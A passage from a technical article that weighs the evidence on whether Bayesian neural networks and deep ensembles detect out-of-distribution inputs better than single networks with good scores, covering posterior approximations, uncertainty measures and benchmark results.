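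When trained with only a few outliers, a standard classifier can classify large parts of the image space as normal. Liznerski and colleagues got better results in this case from a network trained to place the features of normal images near one point and those of outliers far from it. With more than about 32 outliers, the standard classifier did slightly better on natural images.

Outlier exposure detected subtle defects poorly, even with many outliers. MVTec-AD contains photographs of manufactured items such as screws and bottles, some of them damaged. With a large ImageNet collection as the outliers, AUROC was about 70% for the network that clusters normal images and 66% for the standard classifier, while a specialised method scored about 99%. Changing the number of outlier images made little difference, presumably because photographs of cats and trucks show very little about what a damaged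 screw looks like.

### Is the comparison with Bayesian methods fair?

OE has an advantage over a Bayesian network trained only on labelled ID images because it also trains on outliers. For a CIFAR-10 network, these might be photographs of 597 other classes. If the OE network detects outliers better, the reason may be the extra data rather than the method.

Defenders of outlier exposure usually reply that the extra data are easy to collect. Zhang, Feng and colleagues, for example, add that the outliers need no labels, and they consider the added burden minor for a system that has to be reliable. A properly designed experiment also keeps the test outliers out of training. Rival methods are not always free of outlier data either, since researchers often use some outliers to choose the settings of post-hoc scores.

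Varied outliers are easier to collect for some applications than for others. Random photographs are easy to find, but *AP-OOD* (2026) gives two examples where varied outliers are scarce. These are translation from a language with few speakers and detecting faults from the sound of industrial machines, which run normally most of the time and so produce few recordings of faults.

A developer who has suitable outliers and wants the best available detector can reasonably compare outlier exposure directly with a Bayesian network. But that comparison can't show whether Bayesian uncertainty is a better signal of unfamiliarity than softmax confidence. Testing that requires training both networks on the same data, with or without the outliers.

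## How does a Bayesian network produce an out-of-distribution score?

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of values. To score an input, a detector runs the network on it with many plausible sets of weights, then measures either how uncertain the average prediction is or how much the individual predictions differ.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

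The calculation starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w that ignores the training data. For neural networks it is usually a Gaussian centred on zero, with each weight independent of the others. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels D, which is the product of its probabilities for the correct classes. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

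p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

Minus the logarithm of the likelihood is the total cross-entropy loss, so ordinary training searches for the single setting with the highest likelihood. A Bayesian network instead averages its predictions over the whole posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/M) · (p(y | x, w_1) + … + p(y | x, w_M))

Here w_1 to w_M are samples from the posterior.

Suppose there are only two possible settings, A and B, with equal prior probability. A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on each of ten training images, and B gives it 0.8. The likelihoods are 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 and 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11, so the posterior is 76% for A and 24% for B. If A gives a new image a 0.9 probability of being a cat and B gives it 0.3, the Bayesian prediction is 0.76. Ordinary training would choose A and predict 0.9.

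With 100 training images instead of ten, B's share would fall below 0.001% and averaging would change almost nothing. Averaging matters when many different settings fit the data about equally well. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that this is normal for neural networks, because the data don't fully determine their millions of weights.

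### Agreement near the data, disagreement elsewhere

The training data force all these networks to give similar answers on familiar inputs but constrain them much less elsewhere, so researchers hope the networks will agree on ID inputs and disagree on OOD ones. D'Angelo and Henning point out that this is an assumption, and give Gaussian-process regression with a distance-based kernel as a case where it holds.

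A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution directly on functions, without any weights. Its kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance between them:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2l²))

The length scale l determines how quickly the correlation fades. Before training, the variance of the function is 1 everywhere. After training on inputs X, the variance at a new input x* is

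var(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k(x*, X) [K(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x*)

where K(X, X) contains the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs and σ² is the variance of the noise in the training targets. The subtracted term is the reduction in uncertainty due to the data.

With a single training input at distance d, l = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−d²)/1.01. The variance is 0.01 at the training input, 0.64 at a distance of 1, 0.98 at a distance of 2, and almost at its prior level of 1 by a distance of 3. It is a natural OOD score because it depends only on where the training inputs lie; the training targets don't appear in the formula. Ordinary neural networks correspond to other kernels and aren't guaranteed to behave this way.

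### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the label that would remain even with more training data, as with an ambiguous digit. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. An OOD detector should respond mainly to epistemic uncertainty.

For a classifier, the usual way to separate them uses entropy, H(p) = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K), which is zero for a certain prediction and highest for a uniform one:

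H(average prediction) = average of H(individual predictions) + mutual information

The left-hand side, called predictive entropy, measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks' predictions measures the aleatoric part. The remainder, the mutual information between the label and the weights, measures the epistemic part and is zero when all the networks make the same prediction.

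The table shows three cases with two networks and two classes, using natural logarithms.

| Case | Network 1 | Network 2 | MSP of the average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident but opposed | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Both undecided | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Confident and agreed | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

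The opposed and undecided networks have the same average prediction, so they have the same MSP and predictive entropy, but their mutual information differs. If the networks all confidently predict the same class for an unfamiliar input, all three scores miss it, because the predictions are the same as for a familiar image.

Averaging can help even when the score is MSP. The opposed networks each have an MSP of 0.9, so either one alone would seem more certain than an undecided network, but their average has an MSP of only 0.5. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) prove this more generally in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. If two inputs have similar predictive entropy but one has clearly higher mutual information, at least one network in the group must assign that input lower entropy than the other input. A single network can therefore rank the two inputs in the wrong order.

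Earlier experiments often found that predictive entropy worked better than mutual information for OOD detection. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to the lack of ambiguous images in standard datasets. When familiar images rarely have high aleatoric uncertainty, a detector loses little by using predictive entropy, which includes it. To show what happens when ambiguous images are common, they built Dirty-MNIST, which contains equal numbers of ordinary digits and artificial digits with several plausible labels. The entropy of a single network's predictions could not reliably separate these digits from pictures of clothing.

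Mutual information can also be small when networks disagree. Predictions of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) favour different classes, but their mutual information is only 0.02. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, review alternatives that compare the networks' predictions in pairs. One averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. This average responds more strongly to disagreement, but a single near-zero probability can make it extremely large. They also stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, which can change with the choice of model and features.

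A single number also doesn't show which classes cause the disagreement. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) therefore divides mutual information approximately among the classes. Each class contributes the variance of its probability divided by twice the mean. For the opposed networks, each class contributes 0.16, for a total of 0.32, close to the exact 0.37. In the paper's eye disease example, these contributions distinguish confusion between two harmless grades from confusion between a harmless grade and a dangerous one.

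### How to approximate the posterior

None of these scores can be calculated exactly, because nobody can compute the integral over the posterior of a modern network. The table, based largely on Gillis and Trappenberg's survey, lists the main approximations and the resources each needs relative to one ordinary network. S is the number of sampled networks and M the number of separately trained ones.

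| Method | What replaces the posterior | Training cost | Prediction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Samples along a simulated path | Extremely high | S times |
| Variational inference | Usually a separate Gaussian for each weight | About 2 times | S times |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with random units switched off | 1 time | S times |
| Last-layer Laplace | A Gaussian around the trained last layer | 1 time, plus a curvature estimate | About 1 time |
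| SWAG | A Gaussian fitted to weights from late in training | 1 time | S times |
| Deep ensemble | M trained networks | M times | M times |

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where more probable settings lie lower. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its movement in many small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation errors. After enough repetitions, the positions become samples from the true posterior.

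Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network using 512 specialised processors. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass through all 40,960 training images. They ran three chains of 290 samples each, which took about 61 million passes, whereas ordinary training takes a few hundred. Discarding the first 50 samples of each chain left 720 networks. The sample was still imperfect, because although the chains largely agreed on their predictions, the distributions of some weights clearly differed between chains.

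**Variational inference** replaces sampling with optimisation. It chooses a simple distribution q(w), usually with a mean and a spread for each weight, and adjusts it to maximise

average of log p(D | w) under q − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The first term increases as q fits the training labels better, and the second increases as q moves away from the prior. Maximising the first minus the second brings q as close to the posterior, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, as its simple form allows. A posterior can have many separate peaks, called modes, but a distribution as simple as q usually covers only one.

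**Monte Carlo dropout** takes even less compute. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off random units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this during prediction, so repeated passes give different answers. Under certain assumptions, this is a form of variational inference. But the passes all share one set of trained weights, so their predictions tend to be similar.

**The Laplace approximation** starts from the weights w* found by ordinary training and places a Gaussian around them, with covariance

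Σ = −[matrix of second derivatives of log p(w | D) at w*]⁻¹

The Gaussian is narrower in directions where the posterior falls more steeply. For a network with a million weights, the Gaussian's covariance matrix has a trillion entries, so researchers simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer.

Weights sampled from this Gaussian can predict very badly. A real posterior may be lopsided, so a symmetric Gaussian can put samples where the posterior has almost no probability. The usual curvature estimate also treats the network as a linear function of its weights near w*, but predictions are made with the original nonlinear network. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, traced the problem to this mismatch. They instead predicted with the same linear approximation, f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*), where J(x) contains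 the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. This largely removed the bad predictions.

**SWAG** (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights reached during the final phase of training. It also stays around one mode, although researchers can combine SWAG fits from several training runs.

**Deep ensembles** train the same architecture several times, usually five, from different random starting weights, and average the predicted probabilities. A common explanation for their success is that each run ends at a different mode, separated from the others by weight settings that fit poorly. In the HMC experiment, however, predictions varied almost as much among networks from a single chain as among networks from several chains, which suggests that the regions of good settings are more connected than this explanation implies.

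### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

The inventors of deep ensembles presented them as a non-Bayesian alternative. Ensemble training specifies no posterior and gives each trained network equal weight. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing? (2025)* adds that an ensemble would not converge to the true posterior even with infinitely many members, because each member lies at a local mode.

Wilson and Izmailov argue that the aim is to approximate the average prediction, which doesn't require faithful samples from the posterior. In their view, ordinary training approximates the posterior with a single point, and an ensemble improves on this by using several good points. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective (2021)* makes a similar case. The HMC results from Izmailov and colleagues support it, because deep ensembles' predictions were closer to HMC's than those of standard variational inference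 were.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, go further and argue that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging with a prior learned from the data:

1. Choose the prior that makes the training labels most probable. With no restrictions on its form, such a prior puts all its probability on weight settings that fit the data best.
2. All these settings have the same likelihood, so multiplying the prior by the likelihood only multiplies it by a constant. The posterior is therefore identical to the prior.
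3. Equal probabilities on M best-fitting networks satisfy both conditions, and averaging over them gives the ensemble's prediction.

The argument assumes that every member reaches the best possible fit. Its conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a prior with all its probability on one best-fitting network satisfies the same conditions. By this standard, an ordinary network is Bayesian too, so the result can't explain why several networks should detect outliers better than one.

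Classifying ensembles as Bayesian affects how to read experiments, because their results then count in favour of Bayesian methods even when methods that explicitly approximate a posterior do worse.

### Measuring distance in a single pass

Running several networks is slow, and their disagreement is only an indirect sign that an input is far from the training data. Spectral-normalised neural Gaussian processes (SNGP), which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, build distance into one network. The method makes two changes:

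1. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process that uses an RBF kernel on the features. Each logit then has a mean and a variance, and the variance rises as an input's features move away from those of the training data.
2. It applies spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch the difference between two inputs. This is meant to stop the network from mapping an unfamiliar input onto familiar features.

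The second change relies on residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g stretches differences by a factor of at most α, with α below 1, each block changes the distance between two inputs by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. These factors multiply across blocks, so with α = 0.5 and 12 blocks, the final distance is only guaranteed to lie between 0.0002 and 130 times the original. Most of the evidence for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

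SNGP is Bayesian only in its last layer. On CIFAR-10, it took 6.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.9 for an ordinary network, 27.1 for Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness (2022)*, a later paper on SNGP, presents distance from the training data as a complement to the more traditional measure, distance from the boundary between classes.

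Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), proposed by Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the ordinary softmax layer. It also uses spectral normalisation, but measures distance only after training, by fitting a Gaussian to the features of each class. Low density under the combined Gaussians indicates an unfamiliar input. If the density is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous. DDU thus scores the two kinds of uncertainty separately. DUQ, an earlier single-pass method, measures the distance to a central point for each class and, according to *probly (2026)*, does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

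DDU has no distribution over weights. It is closely related to the Mahalanobis score, but gives each class its own covariance matrix and constrains the features during training. Neither SNGP nor DDU accounts for the possibility that a differently trained network might have learned other features, an uncertainty that an ensemble can capture.

### The same score on a different model

Bayesian models are not always used with a Bayesian score. After their 61 million passes through the data, Izmailov and colleagues detected outliers using the top probability of the averaged prediction, which is MSP. For SNGP, Liu, Lin and colleagues used the score K / (K + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), which ranks inputs in the same order as the energy score on the same logits. Of the ten papers on OOD detection and uncertainty from 2016 to 2020 that Mukhoti and colleagues listed, only two tested mutual information.

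A comparison of "Bayesian" with "MSP" may therefore apply the same score to two different models. If the Bayesian model does better, averaging has improved the probabilities, but the experiment hasn't tested whether separating out epistemic uncertainty helps. Comparing mutual information from an ensemble with MSP from a single network changes both the model and the score. To separate their effects, an experiment needs MSP on one network, MSP on the ensemble's average prediction, and mutual information from the same ensemble.

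## How much better are Bayesian networks than the baselines in experiments?

On standard image benchmarks, Bayesian networks and ensembles usually detect outliers slightly better than a single network. Average gains are mostly between zero and six points of AUROC, and a single network with a good post-hoc score often does as well. A few experiments report much larger gains, but their baselines were mostly weak.

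### The closest approximation to the true posterior

When an approximation that uses little compute detects outliers poorly, the cause may be the approximation rather than Bayesian inference. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) experiment by Izmailov and colleagues largely rules out that explanation, because its 720 sampled networks come much closer to the true CIFAR-10 posterior than methods that use less compute. The table compares HMC's AUROC with that of a deep ensemble and two post-hoc scores.

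| Outliers | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 85.7% | 85.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| SVHN | 88.1% | 85.3% | 96.7% | 99.1% |

HMC beat the ensemble by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 but by almost three points on SVHN. ODIN matched HMC on CIFAR-100, and both post-hoc scores did far better than HMC on SVHN.

The table has no result for maximum softmax probability (MSP) on a single network, so it doesn't show how much HMC gained over the simplest baseline. Comparing HMC and the ensemble with ODIN and Mahalanobis changes both the model and the score, because HMC and the ensemble used the top probability of their average prediction. The two post-hoc scores, ODIN and Mahalanobis, are sensitive to tuning and did worse than MSP for CIFAR-10 on OpenOOD v1.5, so their lead here may not carry over to other set-ups.

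All the networks in this experiment trained on 40,960 images without the usual data augmentation, which randomly crops or flips training images. Augmentation is awkward for exact Bayesian inference, because it is unclear how the likelihood should count randomly altered copies of an image. It also greatly improves ordinary networks. In OpenOOD v1.5, a conventionally trained network with MSP scored 88.0% on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, which are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Those test sets only partly overlap with the ones in this experiment, but better ordinary training may well improve detection more than 720 posterior samples do.

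HMC was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks on ordinary test images. But on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, it was the least accurate method tested. At high levels of corruption, even a single ordinary network did better. Someone who chose HMC for its slightly better outlier detection would therefore lose robustness, as they would with outlier exposure.

### Cheaper approximations on small images

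Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee (2020), in *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared more practical methods with a single network. They trained a Wide ResNet on each of four datasets, including FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), and tested it on three others, including bedroom photographs from LSUN.

The table averages the three AUROC results for each training set. The score is always the entropy of the prediction, so only the model changes.

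| Training data | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0% | 81.0% | 88.8% |
| SVHN | 93.6% | 94.2% | 95.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 93.0% | 95.7% | 96.5% |

Across all 12 pairs of datasets, Monte Carlo dropout improved AUROC over the single network by an average of 2.4 points, and SWAG improved it by 5.6. Each method did worse on one pair. SWAG's largest gain was in detecting house numbers with networks trained on CIFAR-100, where AUROC rose from 81.5% to 94.2%.

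Mitros and colleagues write in their abstract that Bayesian models "on certain occasions marginally outperform" conventional networks, but they conclude that Bayesian methods improve detection overall. The abstract's wording fits Monte Carlo dropout fairly well but understates the gains from SWAG.

The reported percentages are also easy to misread because they are relative to the baseline. The 12.6-point gain on house numbers appears as 15.51%. A summary table gives Monte Carlo dropout's average gain with entropy as 6.48%, but the individual results average 2.76%. The table lists the same 6.48% for another method, so it is probably a copying error.

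The single-network baseline was reasonable. It classified 95.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 86.3%, close to what other studies report for ordinary networks. However, SWAG's gain may not have come from sampling a posterior. SWAG extends an earlier technique that averages the weights from late in training, which can improve a network without any sampling. Mitros and colleagues didn't test weight averaging on its own.

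The researchers also tested two methods that don't belong in a direct comparison of Bayesian and ordinary training. One used outliers during training. The other, a classifier that also models the images, did worse than the baseline, mainly because they could not find settings that made it train well.

The widest gap in the study was on adversarial images, which are CIFAR-10 pictures with small changes designed to fool the classifier. At separating these from clean images, the single network had an AUROC of 13.7%, compared with 36.5% for Monte Carlo dropout and 73.8% for SWAG. But a simple defence, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, raised the single network's AUROC to 99.8%. SWAG reached 98.9% with the same defence, so it no longer had an advantage.

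### Ensembles and dropout in OpenOOD

The first version of OpenOOD, by Yang and colleagues, compares Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles with a wide range of other detectors. All the CIFAR networks were ResNet-18s, and the table gives AUROC. PixMix is a data augmentation method that blends patterned pictures into the training images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
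|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 89.6% | 80.1% | 77.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 87.9% | 91.0% | 80.5% | 81.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.3% | 90.4% | 80.1% | 79.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.6% | 93.2% | 82.7% | 80.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.5% | 92.8% | 79.9% | 82.2% |
| PixMix | 93.1% | 95.7% | 79.6% | 85.5% |

Monte Carlo dropout scored between 0.0 and 1.8 points higher than maximum softmax probability (MSP). Temperature scaling of a single network beat dropout in all four columns and on both outlier groups for MNIST. On MNIST, dropout also did worse than MSP on far-OOD inputs.

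The deep ensemble gained between 2.6 and 3.7 points, and its 82.7% was the benchmark's best near-OOD result for CIFAR-100. No post-hoc score improved on MSP by more than a point there. On CIFAR-10, however, nearest neighbours used only one network and came within half a point of the ensemble.

Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The ensemble's gain is more convincing because it appears in every column and in a separate set of tests that split one dataset into known and unknown classes. In those tests, the ensemble averaged 86.1%, compared with 85.5% for nearest neighbours and 83.9% for both MSP and Monte Carlo dropout.

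On CIFAR-100, training and testing took 15,380 seconds for the ensemble and 9,856 for Monte Carlo dropout. Nearest neighbours took 85 seconds, but that excludes training the network it used. PixMix is a fairer comparison because its 4,537 seconds include training. It took less than a third as long as the ensemble and did better in three of the four columns, while the ensemble did better on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100.

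### ImageNet

Results on larger images are less favourable to Bayesian methods. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, built tests of graded difficulty for 525 ImageNet classifiers:

1. Take classes from the full ImageNet collection and remove those that overlap with the 1,000 training classes.
2. For each remaining class, measure how confident the classifier is on 150 of its images. High confidence means that the class is hard to detect.
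3. Sort the classes by this confidence and select 11 groups of 1,000 classes, from the easiest to the hardest.
4. Test the detector on 50 other images from each class in a group.

The procedure starts over for each combination of classifier and score, because outliers chosen to be hard for MSP would give other scores an unfair advantage.

For Monte Carlo dropout, Galil and colleagues averaged the probabilities from 30 passes and used the entropy of the average as the score. This beat the top probability from a single pass, especially on easy outliers. Because this comparison changes both the score and the number of passes, they also computed entropy from a single pass, which usually beat the top probability too. Using 30 passes was only slightly better than single-pass entropy at most difficulty levels, though a few classifiers improved a lot and a few got much worse.

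Changing the score can have a larger effect. Replacing MSP with ODIN improved AUROC by 9% on the hardest outliers for one large transformer, but it made detection worse for some other classifiers.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared a wider range of methods on one architecture. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50, trained it further with each of 18 methods, and repeated the final runs five times. For methods that produce many predictions per image, they tried 14 ways of turning the predictions into one score and kept the best. This should make the Bayesian methods look as good as possible.

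Their outliers are ImageNet test images with moderate corruption, enough to lower accuracy by 27%. The images still belong to the ImageNet classes, so the task is to detect covariate shift, and a method that does well on it may still miss a new kind of object.

The Mahalanobis score detected these corrupted images best, but the researchers had fitted it using corruptions of the same strength. Its advantage vanished when they made the corruption one level stronger. Deep deterministic uncertainty, the single-pass distance method, came last with an AUROC of 67.5%. A shallow ensemble, which is a single network with several output layers, did best among the methods that produce a distribution over predictions.

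The methods differed even less at catching misclassified images. Most were within 1.4 points of the ordinary network's AUROC, and newer methods did not beat deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout. The exceptions, two methods that train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities, caught errors considerably better but misclassified more images. Their lead disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required the methods to have similar accuracy.

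Mucsányi and colleagues also repeated 13 tasks on CIFAR-10. On nine of them, the ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.5 or less with the ranking on ImageNet. A method's lead on small images is therefore a weak guide to its rank at larger scale, and most of the evidence for ensembles and SWAG comes from CIFAR-sized images.

### Very small training sets

Bayesian averaging should help most when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this with 500, 1,000 and 5,000 MNIST digits. They trained a small Bayesian network by variational inference and sampled 500 sets of weights for each prediction. The baseline was an ordinary network of the same type.

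The outliers were pictures of clothing, printed letters, Japanese characters, and handwritten characters from 50 alphabets (the Omniglot dataset). The table gives average AUROC. The nearest-neighbour column uses the better of two scores that measure an image's distance to the training images in logit space.

| Training images | One network, entropy | One network, nearest neighbours | Bayesian, entropy | Bayesian, best score |
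|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 46.8% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 90.4% |
| 1,000 | 73.3% | 87.0% | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| 5,000 | 79.4% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 96.4% |

With entropy as the score for both models, the Bayesian network beat the ordinary network by 39 points with 500 training images and by 16 with 5,000. No other gain on new classes in this literature is as large, but the baseline was very poor. On Omniglot, the ordinary network's AUROC was 14.5% with 500 training images, 85.8% with 1,000 and 71.7% with 5,000. Reversing the detector's scores would have raised the 14.5% to 85.5%. The swings between training set sizes suggest that the network's confidence was badly distorted, perhaps by overfitting.

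The ordinary network may also have been trained less carefully. Raina and Schmah kept the Bayesian weights that did best on held-out images, but they don't mention doing this for the ordinary network. With 500 training images, the ordinary network classified 84.2% of digits correctly and the Bayesian network 92.6%.

Using a better score with the same ordinary network closed most of the gap. With 500 images, nearest neighbours did as well as Bayesian entropy. The best Bayesian score, which applies a nearest-neighbour method to the average logits, still beat the best single-network score by two to seven points. That lead is a more realistic estimate of the Bayesian advantage here, but it is still optimistic because the best score was chosen after testing.

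The experiment also lacks an ensemble of ordinary networks. This is the obvious alternative, since training five or ten networks on so few images would take very little compute. Without it, the results can't show whether variational inference adds anything beyond plain averaging.

The advantage was much smaller in a second experiment with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the Bayesian network used a prior centred on those weights. The Bayesian network raised average AUROC from 90.5% to 91.2% with entropy as the score, and from 90.7% to 92.6% with the maximum logit. Training on 5,000 digits had produced a gain of 16 points, so a small training set evidently doesn't guarantee a large Bayesian advantage. Starting the ordinary network from good weights may remove most of that advantage.

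### Unfamiliar requests to a dialogue system

*Distribution Calibration for Out-of-Domain Detection with Bayesian Approximation* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) reports another large gain. The classifiers sort written requests into 150 types, such as freezing a bank account, and should flag requests that fit none of them. The researchers trained them on about 15,000 requests, using two kinds of text model, an LSTM and the pretrained model BERT.

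The experiments measured F1 for the outliers, which combines the share of unfamiliar requests that were flagged with the share of flagged requests that were unfamiliar. Monte Carlo dropout averaged the probabilities from 100 passes.

| Model and score | One pass | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, MSP | 50.1 | 70.1 |
| LSTM, entropy | 68.1 | 72.0 |
| BERT, MSP | 52.8 | 71.3 |
| BERT, entropy | 69.0 | 72.9 |

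With MSP, dropout improved F1 by 18 to 20 points. But replacing MSP with entropy in a single pass improved F1 almost as much, and dropout then added only about four points. Similarly, on ImageNet, much of the apparent benefit of dropout came from changing the score.

The 18-point difference is odd because both scores are computed from the same probabilities. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose on separate validation data. With MSP, the LSTM caught only 45.6% of unfamiliar requests, so its poor result may come partly from a badly placed threshold rather than from ranking the requests badly.

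The results also depend on the dropout rate. Wu and colleagues trained the networks with 50% of the affected units switched off but switched off 70% at prediction time, whereas the usual Bayesian interpretation uses the same rate for both. When they used 50% for prediction too, F1 with MSP was 65.8, lower than with plain entropy and no dropout. They compared the rates using the same results that appear in their main table, so choosing 70% may also have favoured their method.

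Ten dropout passes raised F1 with MSP to 66.8 and increased the running time by only 0.41%, from 240 to 241 seconds. These times appear to include the four minutes of training, so prediction alone must have slowed by a much larger percentage.

### Disagreement or averaging?

An ensemble could beat a single network even if its members always agreed on the class, because averaging smooths out random differences between training runs. Suppose five networks call an outlier a frog, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who trained only the first network would miss the outlier, but the average of 0.65 is low enough to be suspicious.

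Disagreement between networks about the class also lowers the top probability in their averaged prediction, as it did for the confident but opposed networks in the previous section. Bayesian arguments emphasise this effect.

Wu and colleagues, for example, trained four identical text classifiers from different random starting points. For one unfamiliar request, the classifiers gave very different predictions, some of them highly confident, but their average was close to uniform. For a familiar request to block a bank account, all four identified the type of request correctly, with probabilities of 0.77, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.84.

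The dropout results show the same tendency on the whole test set. After 100 passes, the average prediction's divergence from uniform had fallen from 3.63 to 2.27 for unfamiliar requests, but only from 4.74 to 4.31 for familiar ones. Some of this change may come from switching off so many units, which weakens every prediction, rather than from disagreement between passes.

HMC samples can also disagree on familiar images. Izmailov and colleagues found CIFAR-10 test images for which some samples gave the correct class a probability near one and others near zero. Averaging the predictions lowers confidence on these images too, which helps catch errors but makes the images harder to separate from outliers.

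In these experiments, mutual information, which measures disagreement among the sampled networks, usually detected outliers no better than the entropy or top probability of the average prediction. This suggests that disagreement is not the best sign of an outlier. With 1,000 MNIST digits, Raina and Schmah's Bayesian network had an average AUROC of 90.4% with mutual information and 91.8% with entropy. On CIFAR-10, mutual information reached only 68.7%, far below both Bayesian entropy and the ordinary network. Raina and Schmah attribute the CIFAR-10 result to the simple Gaussian prior. It may have kept the sampled weights so close to the pretrained ones that their disagreements carried little information.

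Mucsányi and colleagues similarly found on ImageNet that scores based on disagreement were often not the best choice, even for methods designed to produce disagreement. When they scored the shallow ensemble by mutual information, its performance fell to the level of the ordinary network.

Mutual information was also less separate from ordinary ambiguity than the theory suggests. Across 12 methods on ImageNet, its rank correlation with the average entropy of the individual predictions was between 0.78 and 0.99, so the two measures ranked images in similar orders and mutual information added little. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rare in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

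Disagreement inside the network may be more informative. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared the feature vectors that one image produces in repeated dropout passes. For two such vectors u and v at an angle θ, the squared distance is

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos θ

Unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter vectors, which can hide the disagreement when it is measured by distance. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees are a distance of 1 apart, while two of length 10 at only 20 degrees are about 3.5 apart. In a network trained on MNIST's digits, the vectors for letters were closer together than those for digits. When Nguyen and colleagues measured only the angle, the letters showed more disagreement, as expected. They report that adding this measure in every layer improved detection of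 unfamiliar images, text and malicious software, though they did not aim to beat the best detectors.

Ensembles may also detect out-of-distribution inputs better because they are more accurate. In Yang and colleagues' tests, averaging raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.1% to 80.5%, and more accurate classifiers tend to be better detectors. Across the 525 ImageNet classifiers, Galil and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and detection performance with MSP, though it was weaker among the most accurate fifth. A proper test would therefore compare an ensemble with one larger network that is equally accurate or takes equally long to train. None of the comparisons here does this, so some of the ensemble's advantage may come from using more computation.

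### Gains and costs

The table lists the gains over a single network, in points of AUROC except in the last two rows, which use F1. "Same score" means the researchers used the same score for both models.

| Method and study | Setting | Gain over one network | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, Izmailov and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | No MSP baseline; 0.4 to 2.9 over a deep ensemble | Over 60 million epochs |
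| Deep ensemble, Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 2.6 to 3.7 over MSP | Several full training runs |
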